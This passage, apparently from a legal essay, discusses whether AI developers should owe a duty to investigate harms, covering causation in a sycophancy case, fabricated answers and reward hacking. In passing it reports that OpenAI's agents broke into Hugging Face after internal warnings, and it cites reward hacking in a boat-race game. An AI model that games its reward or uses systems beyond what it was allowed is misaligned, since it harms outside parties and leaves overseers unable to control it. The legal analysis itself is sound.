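In a sycophancy case, the difficulty would be proving causation. Even if Adam Raine's parents persuaded a court that a proper investigation would have covered long conversations, they would have to prove that OpenAI would have acted on the result in time to save him. American courts sometimes relax this kind of requirement. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 ruling by Judge Guido Calabresi, who held that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type happens, a jury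 may find that the negligence caused it. Without a rule like this, the people a duty to investigate is supposed to protect would often be unable to enforce it.

A two-step rule would have made little difference to Walters, who lost partly because he could not name a precaution OpenAI should have taken. OpenAI knew about fabricated answers, so it had arguably investigated already.

Reward hacking is the worst fit. If the duty to investigate had begun with a boat-race game in 2016, developers would have had almost no idea what to look for, and by 2026 they would have been investigating for nearly ten years. The warnings that mattered came from inside OpenAI, in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Public reports therefore can't be the only trigger for the duty, and a developer's own alerts must trigger it too. The time allowed must also match the danger. The two years the knitting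 companies received would be far too long for a test that a developer can stop the same day.
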